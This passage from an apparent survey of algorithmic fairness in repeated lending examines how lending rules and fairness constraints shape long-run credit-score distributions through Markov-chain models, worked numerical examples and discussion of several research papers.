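A short proof in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) shows why the long-run distribution of scores does not depend on the starting one. It compares a borrower from today's group A with a second borrower from a group A that is already in its stationary state. The two move independently until they have the same score, and then they move together. Each borrower's own transition probabilities are unchanged, so the second always has the stationary distribution, and once they meet, the first always has the same score as the second. The distance between their distributions is therefore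 at most the probability that they have not yet met. If the lender approves only High applicants, a Low and a High borrower in group A fail to meet in a given round only if both stay put or both switch, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. After 20 rounds, the probability that they have not met is under 2 per cent. The argument needs a finite number of scores, and an infinite chain may have no stationary distribution.

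For credit scores, aperiodicity almost always holds. Pal and Mesikepp note that an irreducible chain is aperiodic if people at one score have some chance of staying there, and many people's scores hardly move from one round to the next. Irreducibility is less certain, and modellers often assume it. Rateike and colleagues divide the 2003 credit scores into four categories and give every possible move a positive probability. In their basic version, a refused applicant stays in the same category with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other three with probability 0.033, so even someone in the bottom category can move directly to the top. These small probabilities guarantee that their simulated populations converge.

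When they search for a lending rule, they also test the chain it produces by raising the matrix P to the power n, where n is the number of scores. If every entry of the result is positive, the chain meets both conditions. This test is sufficient but not necessary, although they describe it as exact. Some chains that meet both conditions need more than n rounds before every move is possible.

### One-off subsidies and lasting changes

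Rateike and colleagues use the theorem to distinguish short-term from long-term policy interventions. A short-term intervention changes how many people are at each score but not P, so it cannot change the stationary distribution. A long-term intervention can, because it changes P through the lending rule, the dynamics or the repayment probabilities.

Suppose the lender approves only High applicants, and the share of group B rated High has settled at 25 per cent. In one scenario, a one-time government subsidy pays off enough old debts to raise that share to 60 per cent. In the other, there is no subsidy, but the lender starts approving everyone.

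| Group B at High | At the start | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off subsidy | 60% | 53% | 36% | 29% | 25% |
| Lending to everyone | 25% | 48% | 69% | 70% | 70% |

The subsidy puts group B ahead of group A for a while, and then its effect wears off completely. The group still gains a total of five rounds at High for each person the subsidy lifts (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). If a round is a five-year loan, ten rounds take fifty years, so even a temporary effect may last for most of a borrower's working life.

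In their simulations, Rateike and colleagues took three populations with different starting scores and shifted each score distribution in the third round, as a subsidy or an economic shock might, while keeping the lending rule fixed. One population moved further from equal opportunity and took longer to settle. The other two moved closer, and one of them met the criterion to within one percentage point from the seventh round onwards. All three ended at the stationary distribution they would have reached without the shift. Depending on how it is chosen, a subsidy can therefore make the years before the stationary state more or less fair.

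They then changed the dynamics instead, by giving refused applicants advice from the third round onwards on how to improve their chances, which researchers call recourse. In the new stationary state the lender approved about 94 per cent of the people who would repay, up from about 81 per cent. The size of this gain depends on what the simulation assumes about the advice. Without recourse, a refused applicant had about a 3 per cent chance of moving up one category. With it, the chance was 43 per cent in the advantaged group and 73 to 83 per cent in the disadvantaged group. A disadvantaged borrower who repaid a loan had only a 60 per cent chance. Advice would have to do more for these applicants' credit scores than repaying a loan, so the experiment illustrates the principle but doesn't show what real advice could achieve.

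Changing P does not always change the end state. If group B's chances of rising and falling both doubled, its High share would still settle at 25 per cent, but faster. Raising repayment probabilities also does not help people whom the lending rule excludes. If cheaper credit raised the repayment probability of Low applicants from 0.6 to 0.8 but the lender still approved only High applicants, the two groups' High shares would remain 50 and 25 per cent, because no Low applicant would get a loan to repay. If the lender approved everyone, the same change would raise the shares from 80 and 70 per cent to 83 and 75 per cent.

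Zhang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for people who are either qualified or not. Their model has four probabilities of being qualified in the next round, one for each combination of current qualification and loan decision. Raising any of these probabilities raises the group's qualification rate in equilibrium, so they suggest supporting refused applicants as well as approved ones.

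### Why a gap between groups can last

If the two groups face the same lending rule and have the same repayment probabilities and dynamics, they have the same matrix P. If P also meets the two conditions, both groups converge to the same distribution, however unequal they were at first. Any effect of past discrimination that survives only in today's scores would eventually disappear, so a lasting gap must have another cause.

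The obvious cause of a lasting gap is a difference between the groups in one of the three ingredients. In the example, the groups differ only in their dynamics, which is enough to produce a permanent gap of 25 points when only High applicants receive loans. Giving group B the same chance of rising as group A would raise its High share from 25 to 40 per cent, while giving it the same chance of falling would raise it to 33 per cent. Lending to everyone shrinks the gap to 10 points without removing either difference, because the 0.30 that a loan adds is large compared with the 0.05 difference between the groups.

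A gap can also last because the chain is not irreducible. If a refusal leaves a credit score unchanged, as Liu and colleagues and later Valdrighi and colleagues assume, anyone who falls below a fixed cut-off stays there permanently.

In *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, Aurora Zhang and Anette Hosoi (2024) model each person as having their own repayment probability, which rises by a fixed step after an on-time payment and falls by a possibly different step after a late one. People below the lender's cut-off get no loan, and their probability does not change. In the long run, everyone either becomes certain to repay or is stuck below the cut-off. This is true in both groups and for any cut-off.

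With a cut-off of 0.7 and steps of 0.1 in both directions, a borrower whose score starts at 0.9 has a 99 per cent chance of ending up certain to repay. The chance is 92 per cent for a borrower who starts at 0.8, 65 per cent at 0.7 and zero at 0.6. Two groups under the same rule can therefore have permanently different scores if they start at different points. This also changes the argument about subsidies, because raising a person's score once from 0.6 to 0.7 gives them a 65 per cent chance of becoming certain to repay.

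Zhang and Hosoi also simulated 20 rounds using predicted repayment probabilities for Massachusetts mortgage applicants in 2021. If the penalty for a late payment was smaller than the reward for an on-time payment, repayment probabilities for both Black and white applicants moved towards 1 without any intervention. When the penalty was larger, the outcome depended on policy, and reducing the penalty was one remedy.

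Real low scorers are probably not stuck in this way. Most people in the lowest tenth of the Federal Reserve's scores moved up within 18 months even though new loans are scarce in that group, so scores also recover for other reasons. But a chain with a very small chance of escape, though irreducible, takes a very long time to converge, and within a human lifetime it may look much like one with no escape.

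The theorem also fails if P changes as the population does. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, let a person's chance of becoming or staying qualified depend on how many members of their own group the institution selects. If there is a single attracting equilibrium, the groups become equal. If there are several, groups with identical dynamics can settle at different equilibria. Suppose that High people fall with probability 0.10 in both groups, and Low people rise with probability 0.15 if at least half their group is at High and 0.05 otherwise. A group that starts with 60 per cent at High stays there, and one that starts at 40 per cent falls to 33 per cent. In this example, a one-off subsidy that raised the second group's share at High to half or more would have a permanent effect.

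Models of other fields show similar effects. In *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (2020), people find jobs through others in their group, and a small one-period increase in hiring from the under-employed group raises that group's employment in every later period. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, start with two identical groups that compete for a limited number of college places. Gaps between the groups open by chance, especially in small populations, then fade and open again, and they fade more slowly the more a place is worth. If the group that is ahead gets even a slight extra advantage, the gap becomes permanent. None of these models uses evidence on borrowers, so how strongly a group's present scores affect its members' later chances of credit remains an open question.

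In lending, the rule itself is a more direct reason for P to change. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (2024) models institutions that adjust their selection policies under fairness regulation. The model always has a stationary state in which the groups are equal, but it may also have others in which a gap persists, and the population may end up in one of those. A similar situation arises when a lender recomputes its cut-offs every round to keep true positive rates equal, because each group's chance of a loan then depends on both groups' current scores.

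## Where do groups end up when the fairness rule is reapplied every round?

A lender that recomputes its cut-offs every round is myopic if it considers only the current round's profit. Under equal opportunity, it uses both groups' current scores to find the most profitable pair of cut-offs with equal true positive rates, makes its loans, and repeats the calculation once the scores have changed. The matrix P that turns each group's distribution into the next one stayed the same under a fixed rule, but under a myopic rule it changes with the distributions of both groups. The system is therefore non-linear, and the convergence theorem for Markov chains no longer guarantees a single end state. The groups may settle at one of several equilibria, depending on where they started, or they may never settle.

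### A model in which the lender cannot see who would repay

In their 2020 model, Zhang and colleagues follow each group's qualification rate, the share of its members who would repay a loan at a given time. The rest would default, and the lender sees only a score. Within each group, scores follow one distribution for people who would repay and another for people who would default. These distributions stay fixed over time but may differ between groups. The lender's decision affects whether a person would repay in the next round, so each group has the four transition probabilities mentioned earlier. Here is an invented set.

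| Chance of being qualified next round | If refused | If approved |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay now | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Would default now | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In this model, people with a given score are more likely to repay when a larger share of their group would repay. An unconstrained lender therefore lowers the group's cut-off as that share rises.

Let TPR be the approved share of would-be repayers, as before, and FPR the approved share of would-be defaulters. The chance that a would-be defaulter becomes qualified by the next round is

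gain = FPR × T(default, approved) + (1 − FPR) × T(default, refused),

where T stands for the entries in the table. The chance that a would-be repayer stays qualified is

keep = TPR × T(repay, approved) + (1 − TPR) × T(repay, refused).

The qualification rate then follows the balance equation

Qₜ₊₁ = (1 − Qₜ) × gain + Qₜ × keep.

A group's rate Q stops changing when Q = gain / (gain + 1 − keep). This resembles the earlier formula for the share of a group at High, but gain and keep now depend on Q, because Q affects the lender's cut-off. Under a fairness constraint, they also depend on the other group's Q.

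### Two equilibria for the same lender

Suppose the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.6 and scores applicants only by whether their credit file is good or poor. Of the people who would repay, 80 per cent have a good file, compared with 20 per cent of those who would default. In a group with a qualification rate of 50 per cent, 80 per cent of people with good files would repay, so the lender approves only people with good files. With the probabilities in the table, gain is 0.16 and keep is 0.84, so the qualification rate stays at 50 per cent. In a group with a qualification rate of 20 per cent, only half of the people with good files would repay, so the lender approves no one. Gain is then 0.1 and keep is 0.6, so the rate stays at 20 per cent.

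The 30-point gap between the two groups is permanent, even though they have the same dynamics and face the same profit-maximising lender. The dividing line is a rate of about 27 per cent, at which loans to people with good files just break even.

Now suppose group A's rate is 50 per cent and group B's is 20 per cent, and the lender must satisfy equal opportunity. If the groups are the same size, approving good files earns the lender 0.10 per member of group A and loses it 0.032 per member of group B. The gain is larger, so it approves good files in both groups. Group B's rate rises to 30 per cent after one round and 46 per cent after five, and continues towards 50. The constraint is needed for only one round, because group B is then above the dividing line.

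If group A makes up less than about 24 per cent of applicants, the lender's profits from group A no longer cover its losses from group B. The cheapest way to equalise true positive rates is then to approve nobody. Group A's rate falls from 50 to 35 per cent in the first round and then towards 20, and the groups become equal at the lower rate. A lender with finer scores would tighten its cut-offs instead of stopping lending, but the rates would move in the same direction.

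### When there is an equilibrium, and when there is only one

Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists whenever the cut-offs vary continuously with the two qualification rates and all the transition probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. For uniqueness they give a condition on

h = (1 − keep) / gain,

which at an equilibrium equals the ratio of unqualified to qualified people. Roughly, there is only one equilibrium if h never responds too strongly to a change in a qualification rate, meaning that its slope is always between −1 and 1. This holds if approval and refusal have nearly the same effect on people, because the lender's rule then hardly matters.

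The condition depends on how approval affects people's qualifications. If approval helps people become or stay qualified, the slope must be small with respect to both groups' rates. The table shows this case, since both entries for approved applicants are higher than those for refused ones. If approval weakens the incentive to become or stay qualified, the entries for approved applicants are lower, and the slope only has to be small with respect to the other group's rate.

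Where a group ends up depends on whether approval raises or lowers its qualification rate. When approval helps people become qualified, a group with more qualified people gets more loans, which produce more qualified people, so a group that starts with a high or low rate can stay there. When approval weakens the incentive to become qualified, more loans reduce the rate, which pushes the group back towards the middle.

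The second kind of feedback, in which a positive decision lowers later qualification rates, can overshoot. Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone has a 0.9 chance of being qualified after a refusal and a 0.1 chance after an approval. A group that starts at 90 per cent is so creditworthy that the lender in the example approves everyone, and the rate drops to 10 per cent. The lender then approves nobody, the rate returns to 90 per cent, and the cycle repeats. A group that starts at 50 per cent stays there. Zhang and colleagues stress that their condition guarantees a unique equilibrium but not that the population reaches it. In simulations on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending, they tested 125 sets of transition probabilities for each kind of feedback. The rate oscillated in 29 per cent of the sets with the second kind and in none of those with the first.

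### Why the same constraint can narrow or widen the gap

Suppose would-be repayers have the same score distribution in both groups, and so do would-be defaulters, but group B has worse transition probabilities and so a lower qualification rate. An unconstrained lender sets a higher cut-off for group B, because a given score there goes with a lower chance of repayment. Equal opportunity requires the same cut-off for both groups, because their would-be repayers have the same score distribution. Group B then gets more loans than it would from an unconstrained lender, and group A gets fewer.

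If getting a loan makes people more likely to qualify later, group B's qualification rate rises, group A's falls, and the gap narrows. If loans weaken the incentive to be qualified, both rates move the other way and the gap widens. Zhang and colleagues prove this for equal opportunity and for demographic parity, assuming a unique equilibrium. Group B does not overtake group A in either case. Demographic parity has the larger effect, because group B has fewer people with high scores and needs a lower cut-off than under equal opportunity to reach the same approval rate as group A.

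The result was checked on randomly drawn transition probabilities with bell-shaped score distributions. The table shows the long-run gap in qualification rates, in percentage points, for five of these runs.

| Effect of approval | What differs between the groups | Profit-maximising | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens the incentive | Dynamics | 18.5 | 21.1 | 28.0 |
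| Weakens the incentive | Dynamics | 38.6 | 41.5 | 43.4 |
| Leg up | Dynamics | 61.3 | 48.7 | 36.1 |
| Leg up | Dynamics | 18.2 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Leg up | Scores of would-be defaulters | 26.4 | 17.4 | 0.2 |

When the groups differed in their dynamics, all 18 runs went in the predicted direction, but equal opportunity often made little difference. In five of the nine runs with a leg up, it narrowed the gap by less than one point.

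In the last row, the groups respond identically to decisions, but would-be defaulters in group B tend to have lower scores than those in group A. Under a leg up, and if a repaid loan earns enough relative to the cost of a default, equal opportunity always narrows the gap without reversing it. Demographic parity may narrow it or put group B ahead.

Constraints can also create a gap where none existed. Zhang and colleagues show that, for any pair of score distributions, some transition probabilities bring both groups to the same rate under an unconstrained lender. If the score distributions differ, imposing either constraint then makes their rates unequal, because the lender has to lend more to one group and less to the other than it did before.

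### The lending experiment

Zhang and colleagues then simulated lending on the 2003 credit scores, starting from the Black and white repayment rates given earlier, 34 and 76 per cent. They treated lending as a leg-up case, citing research on group loans in which training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment. That research is stronger evidence for the effect of training than for the effect of approval itself.

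In the runs where both groups had the same dynamics, a refused would-be defaulter had a 10 per cent chance of being qualified in the next round, and an approved would-be repayer had a 90 per cent chance. The researchers varied the chance for approved would-be defaulters and refused would-be repayers from 10 to 90 per cent. Every run reached an equilibrium, and in these runs Black borrowers always ended with the lower qualification rate. Demographic parity generally brought the groups close to equality. Equal opportunity did so only if refused would-be repayers had a good chance of staying qualified. When that chance was poor, the gap under equal opportunity grew as approved would-be defaulters became more likely to be qualified in the next round.

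The balance equation makes this less surprising. If two groups have the same transition probabilities and the same true positive rate, they have the same keep. Any remaining gap must come from gain, which differs only if the lender approves a different share of would-be defaulters in each group. That difference matters more when loans help those people more. Equalised odds also equalises approval among would-be defaulters, so it would close the gap completely in this model if the groups' dynamics were identical.

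In other runs, Black borrowers had lower transition probabilities than white borrowers, and the gap was larger. All of these probabilities are assumptions. At the lowest values, nine out of ten creditworthy people become uncreditworthy after a single loan refusal, which is hard to believe.

### A forward-looking lender that splits the groups

A different model gives a much more favourable result for fairness constraints. Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, give each person a repayment probability that the lender knows, and describe a group by the mean of these probabilities. The spread around the mean always has the shape of a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The mean changes according to

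next mean = β × (approved share) × (mean repayment probability of those approved) + ν × (refused share).

In their main example, β is 0.99 and ν is 0.2. Each approved person contributes almost their present repayment probability to the group's next mean, while each refused person contributes only 0.2, however likely they were to repay. A loan therefore raises the next mean whenever the borrower's repayment probability is above about 20 per cent.

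Any fixed cut-off leads to one stable mean. A myopic profit-maximising lender uses a fixed cut-off here, the break-even point, so both groups converge to the same mean without a fairness constraint. With interest of 25 per cent, the lender breaks even at an 80 per cent chance of repayment. In the example, the shared mean is then a little under a quarter, and the lender refuses nearly everyone in both groups.

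Williams and Kolter report that groups can end up at different levels when the lender plans ahead. In their example, the lender sets a separate cut-off for each group and counts each future round 60 per cent as much as the one before. It will lend to a group at a loss for a while if the group's improvement will let it recover the loss later. This is worthwhile for a group with a starting mean of at least 0.76, and that group's mean rises to 0.976. A group that starts lower ends at 0.617. Williams and Kolter call this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, although the poorer group still ends up far above the level it would reach under the myopic lender.

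They then prove that the two means converge if the lender must obey equal opportunity, demographic parity or a single cut-off for everyone, unless its interest rate is extremely high (above 395 per cent in the example). Under the first two constraints, the group with the lower mean never faces the higher cut-off. Since a lower cut-off leads to a higher long-run mean in the relevant range, that group is always moving towards a higher mean than the other group, so the two means must meet. Once they are equal, both groups face the same cut-off and their means stay equal. The proof treats the means as changing continuously, but with discrete rounds one group could in principle jump past the other.

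If the lender ranks the members of one group less accurately than those of the other, the two groups' means generally never meet, whatever the constraint.

Williams and Kolter ran their model on the 2003 credit scores of Black and white borrowers, with a 21 per cent interest rate. Without a fairness constraint, the mean score of white borrowers rose a good deal and that of Black borrowers stagnated. Equal opportunity raised both means. Demographic parity lowered the white mean at first, but later both groups were better off than at the start. A single cut-off for everyone made the groups equal but left both worse off than under any other rule.

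### Equality at whose level?

Mouzannar and colleagues look more closely at the level at which groups become equal. In their model the lender knows exactly who is qualified, so without a fairness constraint it approves all qualified applicants and nobody else. That already satisfies equal opportunity, so the question is what demographic parity adds. A person's prospects depend on how many members of their own group the lender approves, and both groups follow the same dynamics.

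If group A has the higher qualification rate, the lender can equalise approval rates by refusing qualified people in group A (under-acceptance) or by approving unqualified people in group B (over-acceptance). If the lender gains 1 − c on a repaid loan and loses c on a default, it over-accepts in group B when group A's share of the population is greater than the break-even point c, and under-accepts in group A when that share is smaller. With a break-even point of 82 per cent, for example, the lender over-accepts if group A makes up 88 per cent of the population and under-accepts if it makes up 70 per cent.

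Under-acceptance does not change how the lender treats group B, so group B's qualification rate ends up where it would have without the constraint, and group A's converges to the same rate. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that the groups then become equal from almost any starting point, even if the unconstrained system has several equilibria, provided that staying qualified is at least as easy as becoming qualified. The shared rate is never higher than the one group A would otherwise have reached, and it is often lower.

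Over-acceptance does not change how group A is treated. If group B catches up, the two groups become equal at group A's level. If it does not, the constraint can create a lasting gap between groups that would have become equal without it.

Both outcomes can occur in the earlier example, where the stable High shares were 60 per cent for group A and 33 per cent for group B, if we now assume that Low people have the better chance of rising only when at least half of their group gets loans. Under-acceptance cuts group A's approval rate to group B's 33 per cent, and group A's High share falls to 33 per cent. Over-acceptance raises group B's approval rate to 60 per cent, and its High share rises to 60 per cent.

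### More loans, lower scores

*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a toolkit that Google Research built for simulating decisions with feedback, and a study of repeated lending that uses the dynamics of Liu and colleagues, in which a default lowers a score and a refusal leaves it unchanged. Two groups start with different credit scores. At each step a bank approves applicants whose scores meet a cut-off, and borrowers repay or default at random with probabilities that depend on their scores. The bank learns its cut-offs from the loans it has made. One version of the bank maximises profit, and the other does so while keeping true positive rates equal between the groups at every step.

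The equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximising bank did, and it lent to people who often defaulted. The gap in average credit scores became wider than under profit-maximising, but the disadvantaged group also received many more loans over the whole simulation. Srinivasan concludes that whether the rule helped the group depends on whether welfare is measured by scores or by loans. A loan that ends in default might still have paid for a car or a medical bill, which the model does not count.

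The study also found that equal true positive rates at each step did not produce equal rates over the whole period. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

| | Group A: approved, of those who would repay | Group B: approved, of those who would repay | True positive rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48 of 80 | 36 of 60 | 60% |
| Round 2 | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Both rounds | 112 of 160 | 52 of 80 | 70% in A, 65% in B |

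The pooled rate is an average of the two rounds, weighted by how many people would have repaid in each. Group B had fewer repayers in the second round, when the lender was more generous, so most of its repayers applied in the stricter first round. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subset of the data disappears when the subsets are combined. An auditor who pooled two years of applications could find a violation even though the lender had met the criterion in each year.

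### When borrowers leave

The models so far assume that everyone keeps applying. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) allows people to leave if the system treats them badly. A group's size in the next round is its current size times its retention rate, plus a constant number of new arrivals. If two groups have equal arrivals but one keeps 90 per cent of its members each round and the other 50 per cent, the first ends up five times as large.

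The retention rate is not constant. The decision-maker minimises its average error over everyone present, so errors about a group count for less as the group shrinks. The cut-offs then suit the larger group better, and more members of the smaller one leave. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues prove that once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling. They prove this for a single cut-off, for demographic parity and for a version of equal opportunity that equalises approval among would-be defaulters, and they note that the analysis is essentially the same for would-be repayers. New arrivals keep the group from disappearing, but its share can become very small.

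Groups' shares stay in proportion to their arrivals if the constraint equalises, across groups, whatever makes people leave. If people leave because of errors, equalising error rates keeps the shares in proportion. Loan applicants may instead leave because they are refused, in which case demographic parity would be suitable because it equalises refusal rates.

Departures can also distort the measurement of fairness. Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues' *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates borrowers in a social network, each with ten neighbours, eight of them from the same group. Borrowers who would have defaulted leave when they are refused. Those who would have repaid leave after two refusals in a row, or after one if neighbours from their own group are refused more often than those from the other. The lender maximises accuracy, with or without a fairness constraint.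 One of the constraints is causal and requires that a person's group make no difference to their chance of approval at a chosen future date.

| After five rounds | Still applying | Gap in retention between groups | Long-term unfairness (0 is fair) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 15.0% | 14.0 points | 0.244 | 73.4% |
| Equal opportunity | 22.4% | 3.6 points | 0.329 | 69.0% |
| Demographic parity | 18.0% | 2.8 points | 0.610 | 68.5% |
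| Causal constraint | 24.2% | 1.6 points | 0.053 | 68.3% |

The lender with no constraint had lower measured long-term unfairness than one under equal opportunity or demographic parity. But part of this apparent fairness was survivorship bias, because the people the lender had treated worst had left. After five rounds, only about 8 per cent of the disadvantaged group were still applying, compared with about 22 per cent of the other group. When the researchers reran the simulation with everyone forced to stay, measured unfairness was higher both without a constraint and under equal opportunity.

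The ranking of the constraints is less certain. Whatever the lender does, the advantaged group's features improve by 1.0 each round and the disadvantaged group's by only 0.2, so under a constraint that ignores the future, the simulation keeps widening the gap between the groups. The study covers five rounds of synthetic data, and the researchers present the results as preliminary.

### Why the results conflict

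The most important disagreement is over how refusal affects an applicant. In Williams and Kolter's example, a refused applicant's contribution to the group's mean drops to 0.2, so lending to someone with an even chance of repaying helps the group a great deal. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged, and the same loan lowers the borrower's score by 37.5 points on average. A constraint that makes the lender lend to such applicants in group B will therefore close the gap in the first model and widen it in the second. Neither team used records of refused applicants to estimate the effect of refusal.

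The models also differ on whether the groups respond alike. Mouzannar and colleagues and Williams and Kolter give both groups the same dynamics, so a gap can come only from different starting points or from how the lender treats the groups, and a constraint may be able to remove it. In the 2020 model, Zhang and colleagues allow the dynamics to differ, which limits what any cut-off can do. With the transition probabilities in the first table, a group's long-run rate is 20 per cent if the lender approves nobody and 80 per cent if it approves everybody. If the other group's range were 85 to 95 per cent, no pair of cut-offs could make the two rates equal without a change in the dynamics.

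Raab and Liu, who built a later model of credit decisions, object to assuming inherent differences between groups. They prefer to explain gaps by unequal starting conditions in populations that have little contact with each other. Their objection is reasonable when a difference is treated as natural, but transition probabilities can also represent family wealth or the quality of local schools, which differ between groups for historical reasons and affect how well a person recovers from being refused credit.

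The papers also make different assumptions about the lender. An institution that can see who would repay satisfies equal opportunity without losing profit, whereas one that sees only scores must move its cut-offs. In Williams and Kolter's model, a myopic lender brings the groups together and a forward-looking one separates them. In the two-file example above, even a myopic lender keeps them apart. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the transition probabilities are extremely hard to measure and that a small change in them can reverse the conclusion.

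## What changes when the lender aims at a fair stationary state?

A myopic lender recomputes its cut-offs every round and accepts whatever long-run state results. In the approach of Rateike, Valera and Forré, the lender first chooses a stationary state and then searches for one fixed rule that leads to it. Because the rule never changes, each group's scores again follow an ordinary Markov chain, and the convergence theorem ensures that the population converges to the chosen state from any starting point. This does not guarantee anything about the rounds before that.

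### The optimisation

A lending rule τ, the repayment probabilities and the dynamics together determine each group's matrix P, and therefore its stationary distribution π*. Rateike and colleagues search for the rule that scores best on some objective at π*. The rule must meet the target's constraints at π*, and each group's chain must be irreducible and aperiodic.

They study two targets. The first suits a bank that wants profit but has to satisfy equal opportunity:

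maximise Σ g Σ π*(x)τ(x)(ρ(x) − c), subject to |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| ≤ ε.

The outer sum runs over the two groups, g is a group's share of applicants, and ε is the largest gap in true positive rates that the bank tolerates, usually 0.01. The second target suits a non-profit lender that wants as many people as possible to be able to repay, but cannot run at a loss:

maximise g(A)Q(A) + g(B)Q(B), subject to profit ≥ 0.

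Q is each group's qualification rate at the stationary distribution. Under the second target, a loan counts only if it raises someone's later ability to repay or helps the lender break even.

### What the lender gains and gives up

The earlier two-score example shows how a lender that aims at a fair stationary state differs from a myopic one. Low applicants repay with probability 0.6 and High applicants with probability 0.9, and a loan adds 0.30 to a Low applicant's chance of rising to High. If the lender approves only High applicants, 50 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B end up at High. Suppose instead that the lender always approves High applicants and chooses what fraction of Low applicants to approve in each group.

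With the original break-even point of 0.7, an unconstrained myopic lender approves no Low applicants, while a lender that maximises profit at the stationary state approves all of them. Profit per member rises from 0.10 to 0.14 a round in group A and from 0.05 to 0.11 in group B, because the loans create enough High applicants to more than offset the losses on Low applicants. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 100 per cent, so requiring equal opportunity does not reduce this lender's profit.

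With a break-even point of 0.8, a Low loan loses 0.2 and a High loan earns only 0.1. Lending to Low applicants is no longer profitable even in the long run, so the constraint now affects the lender's choice. The most profitable rule that satisfies it approves no Low applicants in group A and two in every eleven Low applicants in group B, chosen at random. Group B's share at High settles at 41 per cent, and both groups have a true positive rate of 60 per cent.

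The table shows how group B's share changes from its old value of 25 per cent when the lender uses this fixed rule and when it recomputes the fraction every round to keep the rates equal.

| Group B | First round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: Low applicants approved | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Fixed rule: true positive rate | 45% | 57% | 59% | 60% |
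| Recomputed rule: Low applicants approved | 40% | 19% | 18% | 18% |
| Recomputed rule: true positive rate | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Both lenders reach the same outcome here, but the fixed rule starts with group B 15 points behind group A. The advantage of the fixed rule is that a Low applicant in group B has the same chance of a loan in every round, whereas under the recomputed rule an identical applicant has a much better chance in the first round than in the sixth. Rateike and colleagues argue that this kind of consistency supports public trust in lending decisions.

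### Is the problem linear?

Rateike and colleagues describe the problem as linear when the number of scores is finite. A linear problem would be easy, since standard methods find its best solution with certainty. But stationary shares are not linear in the approval probabilities. In the example, if the lender approves a fraction a of group A's Low applicants, the group's share at High is

(0.1 + 0.3a) / (0.2 + 0.3a).

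This is 50 per cent when a is 0 and 80 per cent when a is 1. When a is 0.5 it is 71 per cent, which is higher than the 65 per cent average of the two.

The usual remedy is to change the unknowns. Let m(x, 1) be the long-run fraction of a group that is at score x and approved, and m(x, 0) the fraction at score x and refused. These frequencies add up to 1, and at every score the inflow must equal the outflow:

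m(k, 0) + m(k, 1) = Σ [m(x, 0)P₀(x, k) + m(x, 1)P₁(x, k)],

where P₀ and P₁ hold the chances of moving from x to k after a refusal and after an approval. This condition is linear in m. So is profit, Σ m(x, 1)(ρ(x) − c), and so is the qualification rate, Σ [m(x, 0) + m(x, 1)]ρ(x). The qualification target therefore really is a linear problem, and the lender can recover its rule afterwards as τ(x) = m(x, 1) / [m(x, 0) + m(x, 1)].

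Equal opportunity is different, because a group's true positive rate is a ratio:

TPR = Σ m(x, 1)ρ(x) / Σ [m(x, 0) + m(x, 1)]ρ(x).

The equal opportunity constraint limits the difference between the two groups' approval rates among qualified applicants. Each of these rates is a ratio whose denominator is the group's qualification rate, which depends on the lending rule. Clearing the fractions multiplies group A's frequencies by group B's, so the constraint is quadratic. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022) reach the same kind of problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, where they impose equal opportunity in every round. They note that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

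With two groups and one constraint, there is a simple way round this. The two rates are within ε of each other exactly when both lie between t and t + ε for some number t. Once t is fixed, that condition is linear:

tQ ≤ Σ m(x, 1)ρ(x) ≤ (t + ε)Q for each group.

The lender can solve one linear problem for each t on a fine grid from 0 to 1 and keep the most profitable answer.

Rateike and colleagues instead use a general-purpose search over the approval probabilities, starting from 0.5 for everyone. With four scores and two groups, the search has only eight unknowns and takes under ten seconds on a laptop. It can handle non-linear constraints, so the word "linear" probably had little effect on their results. But it can stop at a rule that is better than similar rules without being the best overall.

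*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) defines fairness differently, which makes the problem exactly linear. It compares each group's average benefit over time, with later rounds counting for less. For equal opportunity, it uses people's state at the start to determine who is qualified, so the denominators are constants. The drawback is that someone who becomes creditworthy later does not count as qualified.

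The convergence conditions also affect whether a solution in terms of frequencies is valid. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) points out that a rule derived from such a linear problem may fail to produce the frequencies in the solution. In lending, for example, if refusal never changes a score, any distribution of refused people across scores is stationary, so the solution could meet the target with refused people at convenient scores that nobody has reached. This cannot happen if people can move from any score to every other score.

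### The lending experiment

Rateike and colleagues tested the equal-opportunity target on their four-category version of the 2003 credit scores. They took the starting scores and repayment probabilities of Black and white borrowers from the data, set the break-even point at 0.8, and simulated the population for 200 rounds under assumed dynamics.

In the main version, called one-sided, a refusal rarely changes an applicant's category. A white borrower who repays moves up one category with probability 0.4, and a Black borrower who repays does so with probability 0.6, so by assumption the disadvantaged group gains more from a repaid loan. According to the text, a default leaves the score unchanged, but under the published transition probabilities a defaulter falls to the lowest category with probability 0.9, whatever their score was. This penalty affects much of what follows.

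The comparison models were logistic regressions, a standard prediction method, trained on fresh data every round. One had no fairness constraint, and the others were trained with a penalty for unequal true positive rates.

| Rule | Profit | Gap in true positive rates | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, no constraint | Highest | Large | Much closer to the repayment rate in group A than in group B |
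| Retrained, weaker penalty | Negative | Moderate | About 90% of group A and 85% of group B |
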